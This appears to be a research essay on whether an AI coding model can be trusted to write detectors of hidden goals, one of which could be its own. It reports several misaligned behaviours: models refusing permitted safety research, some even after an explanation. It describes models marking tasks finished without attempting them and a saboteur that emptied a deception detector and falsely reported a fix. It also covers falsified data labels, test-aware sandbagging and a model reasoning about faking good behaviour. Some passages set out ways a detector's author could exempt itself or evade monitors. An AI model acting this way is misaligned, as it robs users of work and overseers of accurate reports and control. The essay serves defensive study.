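The coding model may know from published research that tools which find planted goals can be of little help in finding behaviour that nobody planted. It could then build a tool that is excellent at finding goals like the preference for Larkspur and passes every held-out test, and still expect to remain undetected without having to sabotage anything.

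The author may also doubt that anyone would act on a white-box detector's alarm. The title of Redwood Research's post suggests that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to convince people.

Refusing to build a detector may look suspicious. If developers announce that they will investigate any model that refuses, they increase *s* and give misaligned authors more reason to deliver. Economists call the result a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal, so the signal carries no information. The developers get more detectors but can infer less from each delivery.

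Some misaligned models would not weigh the risk of exposure before building the detector. A model that treats its habit of pleasing people as good service would not identify that habit as a goal to protect, so it would build the tool as readily as an aligned model. Unlike applicants, who decide whether to study for a degree, a model may also build the detector out of habit, because developers reward coding models for finishing the tasks they receive.

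Models already do alignment work on request. Anthropic's agents, for example, trained faults out of small models. This is weak evidence about the agents' own goals, because they had no obvious reason to protect those faults. Similarly, a detector of planted goals may not seem like a threat to the AI that builds it.

### A cost that depends on the answer

A detector threatens a misaligned author only if it would catch that author. Similarly, a hotel beside a motorway could safely promise a refund for noise from the lift, and a traveller who does not know which noises the refund covers cannot tell from the promise how quiet the room is. Developers who treat the detector's delivery as a costly signal are assuming that it works on the coding model, which is what they wanted to find out. If they already knew that it worked, they could run it on the coding model and would not need the signal.

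A misaligned coding model's incentive not to deliver a detector depends on whether it expects the detector to catch it, and it can be wrong about that. If a misaligned model would have expected to be caught, delivery is informative even if the detector would in fact have missed it. But developers would need to know what such a model would expect, and they could not safely rely on the coding model's own account.

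A misaligned author that can predict its detector's results can also choose to deliver blind detectors more often than working ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 author models are misaligned, and two thirds of those would write a detector that is blind to their goal, while the rest would write one that works on them. If they deliver 80% of the blind detectors and 20% of the working ones, they deliver about 53 blind detectors and 7 working ones, or 60 in total, as in the earlier example. The blind share rises from 67% of the detectors they write to 89% of those they deliver.

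Developers then run each detector on its author. For simplicity, we assume that working detectors always catch misaligned authors and that there are no false alarms. Seven misaligned authors fail, and the other 53 pass along with 720 aligned ones, so about 93% of the authors that pass are aligned. Developers who still believed that 67% of the detectors were blind would expect to catch 20 misaligned authors and miss only 40. They would be counting the delivery and the clean result as separate evidence, although the author's choice to deliver made a clean result more likely.

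The argument still has some force when the coding model knows its goal, expects the detector to reveal it, and would rather refuse or do poor work than take that risk. Developers could make delivery of a detector stronger evidence by telling the model in advance that they will run the detector on it, and by letting it decline without penalty. This should make a misaligned model less willing to deliver, if it believes the developers. But an aligned model might also decline more often, and a model that expects the detector not to catch it would still have no reason to refuse.

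### Testing whether models undermine safety research

Nobody can measure how often misaligned models build working detectors, because researchers have no collection of detector-building models they know to be misaligned. They can at least test whether current models refuse or sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

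They placed each model in a simulated AI company, where it worked as a research assistant. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, wrote the users' messages and the results of the assistant's actions, using a modified version of the auditing program Petri. Each scenario combined four choices:

- The purpose of the research could concern safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or ordinary skills such as mathematics.
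- The work could involve writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors for a model's live traffic.
- The model under study could be the assistant itself or a different model.
- The assistant could work alone or with a user.

Choosing monitors is the closest of these tasks to building a detector. In the safety scenarios, the researchers also told Sonnet 4.5 to convince the assistant that the task was against its own interests, without provoking an outright refusal.

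Souly and colleagues found no clear case of sabotage. A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a few, but people checked a subset and judged them all false alarms. In most, the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a choice that was not the best. Souly and colleagues could not rule out sabotage in these cases, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

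Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused openly. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. The models that refused sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping with their own training, or to changing production models without proper human oversight.

A model that refused in order to protect itself should refuse more often when it is the one under study. Overall, refusal rates did not depend on whether the research concerned the assistant or another model, but they depended heavily on the purpose of the research. This suggests that the models mostly objected to the kind of research rather than to a threat to themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a model could expect the other model to replace it.

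The objections sometimes affected AISI's own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some of the scenario descriptions, saying it did not want to help with research involving deception. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, until a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. The early Opus 4.5 refused that task even with the explanation.

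Refusals like these make it harder to treat unwillingness as a sign of misalignment. A careful model might decline to build a detector because it thinks people should supervise the work more closely, and a misaligned model could give the same reason. Whether a model does the task may also depend partly on how many times someone asks. When the assistants worked alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it, but sometimes did it after two or three automatic reminders.

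### Models that recognise the test

Souly and colleagues searched the transcripts for any mention of being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. The early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. The models often still treated the situation as real afterwards. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning.

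The researchers also showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked them directly which was more likely to be a test. To separate the effect of the simulation from that of the task, they reran ordinary coding tasks from AISI's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the simulation. The best model identified the simulated version only 62% of the time, so the simulation itself was fairly convincing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive.

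Souly and colleagues argue that this second sort of recognition does not necessarily invalidate a test. The model would be just as suspicious if real users gave it the same sensitive tasks, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. A request to build a detector of hidden objectives is likely to raise the same suspicion in both settings. A misaligned author that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore also build a good detector for real use, but its cooperation would not distinguish it from an aligned author.

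The study also covers a limited set of scenarios. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody will notice, or after some trigger they did not try. Their results are some evidence that these four models do not readily sabotage safety research. Nobody knows whether any of the four is misaligned, so the results are not evidence about what a misaligned model would do.

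### Results for newer models

AISI later ran its safety research scenarios on GPT-6 Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that rarely refuses is more useful to researchers, but its agreement to build a detector is less informative because it would probably have agreed anyway.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated study of AI welfare, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data could harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. A rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34 cases. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims or withheld corrections.

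The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret because Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also says it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in secret.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suspects that this already happens. Transformer, an AI news site, quoted him as very worried that Astra was holding back on safety tasks it disliked. His worry is informed, but it is not a measurement. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, said he was not encouraged to see particular kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero between the two models, because OpenAI might have suppressed those behaviours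 without changing the drives behind them. If he is right, a misaligned author could become more cooperative in tests while keeping its goal.

The evidence on newer Claude models is less reassuring than AISI's case study. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that in AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The rate could still be low if it started very low, but the increase means that a clean result for one model may not hold for the next.

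Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which followed in September 2026, reports that internal monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

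eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, so there is less outside evidence about this model. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the models it had tested that were best able to control what appears in their written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If such a model wrote a detector and left out the one check that would have exposed it, its written reasoning might not show that it had considered the check.

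## Trying the detector on altered copies of its author

Developers don't know which hidden objectives the coding model has, if any, but they can train a copy of it to prefer Larkspur and to deny that preference. They then run the detector that the unaltered coding model wrote and see whether it finds the preference. Of the tests with a known answer, this one is closest to running the detector on the model that wrote it.

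Held-out organisms usually start from smaller or older models. The copy is about as capable as the author and processes text in nearly the same way, so it can expose failures that weaker organisms would not. For example, it may recognise an interrogation script as a test where a small Llama model would not. The copy's weights contain no record of the conversation in which the author wrote the detector. In real use, however, the coding model might come across the detector's code in the company's files, so the developers should test the copy with and without that code in its context.

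The developers also need a matched benign copy as a control, but that copy inherits any hidden objective the coding model already has. If the detector flags both copies, it may have raised a false alarm or found something real in the original. It is easier to tell which if the detector names what it found instead of returning only a score. "Favours Larkspur" should appear only for the altered copy, while "tells people what they want to hear" might appear for both, which would give the developers a reason to investigate the original.

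The developers could also plant the tendency to please people, which the original may already have in a weaker form. They could average the altered copy's weights with the original's to produce a series of copies with progressively weaker tendencies, then find the weakest that the detector still reports. If the detector only reports tendencies much stronger than any the original could plausibly have, then its failure to report one in the original is little evidence that the original lacks it.

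### When the altered copy writes a detector too

The unaltered coding model does not favour Larkspur, so it has no reason to omit a check for that preference or to regard it as normal. If the coding model has a hidden objective, however, the detector's author and its target share it. To recreate that situation, the developers have the altered copy write its own detector, using the same brief, tools and budget that the original had. They then run both detectors on the held-out organisms and on the altered copy.

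| Original's detector on the altered copy | Altered copy's detector on the altered copy | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the goal | Finds the goal | Having this goal did not stop the copy from writing a detector that reveals it. The original would probably also have written a working detector if it had had this goal. |
| Finds the goal | Misses the goal | The goal, or the training that planted it, made the copy's detector worse at finding it. If the original has a goal of this kind, its own detector may have the same gap. |
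| Misses the goal | Finds the goal | The original left out a check that the copy included. The copy may have given its goal away by its choice of checks. |
| Misses the goal | Misses the goal | The goal is too hard for both detectors, or the copy has lost it. The test cannot show whether having the goal affects the author. |

If the altered copy's detector misses the copy's own goal, its results on the held-out organisms can help explain why. If it also does badly on those, the extra training may simply have made the copy a worse programmer. The benign copy should also write a detector, to show how much the training reduces programming skill. The most worrying result would be a detector that does as well as the original's on every held-out organism and misses only its author's goal, because it would show that an excellent score doesn't rule out this failure.

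They still would not know whether the copy left the gap on purpose. The detector is useless against that goal either way, but they would have reason to distrust the copy's other work if the omission was deliberate, and to write better instructions if it was accidental.

One detector from each author is too few, because a model writes a different program each time. If each author had an even chance of writing a detector that finds the goal, the original's would succeed and the copy's would fail in a quarter of trials. Suppose each writes ten, and nine of the original's find the goal but only three of the copy's do. If having the goal didn't affect the copy's detectors, a gap this large in that direction would occur about 1% of the time. The developers would also have to repeat the test with other goals, since one altered copy shows the effect of only one goal.

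### Three saboteurs that did not hide

Nobody seems to have published either version of this test with an AI-written detector. The closest work is the January 2026 audit by Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which found three models that sabotaged openly and cleared two benign ones.

All five models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with Sonnet 4.5 Internal, a version with extra training on Anthropic's own code and projects, which also served as one of the two benign models. To make a saboteur, they told this model to sabotage work for Anthropic and collected its responses. They then deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained a copy of the model on the rest. Two saboteurs were trained on responses meant to be subtle, and one on responses meant to do as much damage as possible. One of the subtle saboteurs was also trained on invented documents in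 which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. The other benign model was trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

One conversation comes close to an author sabotaging a detector. The most destructive saboteur had to repair a crashing program that searched model outputs for signs of deception and self-preservation. It replaced both lists of warning signs with empty ones, so the program could run but would no longer detect either behavior. It then reported that it had fixed the problem.

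The auditing agent was Anthropic's internal version of Petri, run with the settings of a real pre-release audit. It produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Treutlein and colleagues do not name the model that powered the agent, so it is unclear how closely the auditor was related to its targets. They also do not say that an AI wrote the tool. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

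Without Bowman, the agent would have caught only the most destructive saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and nearly always noted it when reviewing single conversations. But this evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. All five models misbehaved in minor, erratic ways, which hid the difference between the subtle saboteurs and the benign models. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

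Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use, though that would have been a different test. The two benign models also scored clearly higher than the customers' version, so a developer who used that version as the only standard might have flagged all five models.

Another part of the study is closer to the altered-copy test. Before the game, Sonnet 4.5 Internal graded its own altered copies' responses to held-out tasks. It found unmistakable sabotage from every saboteur and none from the benign models, but when it looked for subtle flaws that might be sabotage, it found some in the benign models' work too. A model can therefore recognise blatant sabotage by an altered copy of itself, at least when its instructions tell it what to look for and it does not share the copy's goal.

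### Why the lack of concealment matters

The researchers did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. The instructions behind the training data forbade any mention of sabotage outside the private reasoning, but the models often revealed it anyway. In one conversation, a saboteur refused an unauthorised request to release another model, which would have looked like good behaviour to anyone who read only the final answer. In its reasoning, it had stated its hidden goal and said that the request might be a test and that refusing would win it more freedom for real sabotage later.

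The agent also obtained incriminating statements by prefilling the models' answers. Treutlein and colleagues warn that prefilling may work only on models that learned from instructed examples or invented documents. They doubt that the audit depended on it, because Bowman also found overt acts of sabotage by every saboteur. But a model that left only flaws resembling honest mistakes would give an auditor no overt acts to find. The auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their agents do this well.

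The audit was in some ways harder than the word "overt" suggests. On coding tasks from Anthropic's customers, the two subtle saboteurs committed unmistakable sabotage less than 1% of the time, and the agent still produced examples of it. But the agent was tested on only three saboteurs. It missed none, which still leaves a 95% upper bound of 63% on the miss rate, and the three models are hardly independent because they share an origin and a target.

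### Later exercises

Later in 2026, Anthropic tried its audit on a model organism with a behaviour chosen to be harder to find. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that put faults into code only under conditions that an audit was unlikely to recreate. The audit missed the behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected it, and its training monitors flagged the data that had taught it. Again, Anthropic had not trained the model to avoid talking about the behaviour.

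Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that audits can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs during testing. It adds that its staff were not using models in the way that would have triggered the faults at the time. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool could change how staff use the models. An AI-written detector with the same gap would need a second safeguard to monitor what the coding model does after the model passes.

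This was Anthropic's fourth exercise with deliberately misaligned models. Only one of them, the 2025 game with the reward-seeking Haiku model, involved extensive work to make the misalignment hard to discover. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully repeated its exercises on model organisms made from its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

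Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the saboteur audit with concealment training. Anthropic's list of its alignment research posts up to July 2026 includes neither that nor an experiment in which an altered copy writes a detector. Laboratories may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest match to an altered author uses a person in place of a model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert sabotage safety experiments, and human auditors did little better than chance at identifying the sabotaged ones.

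### Detectors from unrelated authors

Developers can give models from other companies the same instructions for building a detector, then run all the detectors on the coding model. If the coding model left out a check because of its own goal, a model without that goal may have included it. People can investigate where the detectors disagree, though disagreement alone does not establish which detector is right. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because models from different companies share many errors.

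Altered copies make the comparison more informative. Suppose the coding model and a model from another company each write a detector, and each company plants goals in ten copies of its own model. The coding model's detector finds nine of the goals in the other company's copies but only five in its own. This could mean that the coding model's copies are harder to read. If the other company's detector finds nine in those same copies, that explanation looks unlikely, and the coding model's detector probably has a weakness for its own kind. (These numbers are invented.)

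Companies have already exchanged audits, though not detectors. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models, each using its own methods. Such exchanges also make a company less reliant on its own models as judges. Anthropic relies on them considerably, using Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, so a grader could in principle help a related model hide its goal.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading conversations that Claude had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by keyword search, or in other ways that did not depend on Claude's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of tampering. Anthropic also ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor might have reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing worrying, though a Claude model did most of the grading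 in these tests too. When told they were grading their own answers, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed almost no favouritism, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount on ambiguous questions.

Reading randomly chosen conversations is a practice worth copying for an AI-written detector, because people who read only the conversations it flags will never see what it missed. But even a careful reader may miss a goal that slightly biases many answers without making any single one suspicious.

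### Organisms from an outside party

A company that builds both the detector and the model organisms may overlook the same kinds of goals in both. An outside party would plant goals the company did not think of and would have less reason to make the test easy. The sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues similarly separated the people who built the models from the people who examined them.

Altered copies of the author are harder for outsiders to obtain, because making one requires training the coding model's weights, which companies guard closely. The outsiders could instead write the training data and have a small group at the company, cut off from the people who run the detector, do the training. The outsiders would then check that the copy had learned the goal and kept it secret. The group would also have to keep the training data away from the coding model, which is difficult in a company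 where that model does much of the work.

Outsiders have already had some of the necessary access. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models they tested, including one not yet released. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and, according to Anthropic, found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The exercise shows that outsiders can find new weaknesses but can also miss more serious ones.

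### Freezing the detector before naming the target

If the coding model knows that its detector will examine it, it could write an exception for itself. A few lines that recognise its number of layers or its tokenizer would be enough to return a clean result, without mentioning a name. It might also choose a cutoff that happens to suit models like itself, which would look less suspicious.

The holder of the model organisms can freeze the detector before choosing the target at random, so that nobody can tailor the detector to a known target, including developers who want their own model to pass. The pool of possible targets should include the coding model, its altered and benign copies, and models from other families. A reviewer should still check the detector's code for anything that identifies a model, because the coding model may guess that it is in the pool.

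White-box detectors complicate this, since an activation oracle has to learn to read one particular model's activations. The coding model could supply the training recipe instead, and the holder could apply it to whichever model is drawn. A secret draw would not help against a blind spot that the coding model is unaware of, because the detector would have that blind spot whatever the target was.

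### Earlier versions of the author

Developers can also run the frozen detector on checkpoints, which are copies of the coding model saved during training. If a finding appears at one checkpoint and persists in later ones, developers know which stretch of training data to examine.

Anthropic (2025) described an audit of Claude Opus 4 that covered earlier snapshots as well as the final model. The earliest snapshots behaved erratically and often played characters with undesirable goals. In some cases, an early snapshot adopted the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research. Nobody had planted the character on purpose, and the researchers concluded that it probably came from transcripts of that research in the training data. Anthropic confirmed that the behavior occurred only in rare contexts and largely removed it.

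None of the checkpoints showed significant signs of a coherent hidden goal. This result is harder to interpret, since the same methods may have missed the same goal each time. Comparing checkpoints can only reveal changes between them, so it would miss a goal that was present in all of them or one that grew too slowly for neighbouring checkpoints to differ much.

Developers could also have earlier checkpoints of the coding model write detectors. If an early checkpoint writes a check for flattery and the finished model does not, training may have changed which behaviours the model flags as faults. This resembles the altered-copy experiment, except that ordinary training made the alteration. Early checkpoints are worse at programming, so developers should compare the behaviours each version proposes to check rather than the scores of the finished detectors.

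### A goal planted in a copy is still planted

An altered copy matches the author in size, design and most of its training, but its goal comes from a short extra round of training. Even if both detectors find every planted goal in every altered copy, they may be responding to traces that only this extra training leaves.

Developers can narrow this gap by changing a copy's incentives and letting training produce the goal. Anthropic reports an exercise of roughly this kind with four variants of Claude Sonnet 4, which became subtly misaligned through realistic variations on its usual training. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their comparison models, and a brief human review found deception serious enough to start a major investigation. The review also found that the comparison models behaved in worrying ways because of how Anthropic had trained them, though to a lesser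 extent. An exercise like this can show that a detector flags a problem, but because nobody writes the goal down in advance, there is no exact answer to check the detector's description against.

Audits have already proved incomplete on unaltered models. In September 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
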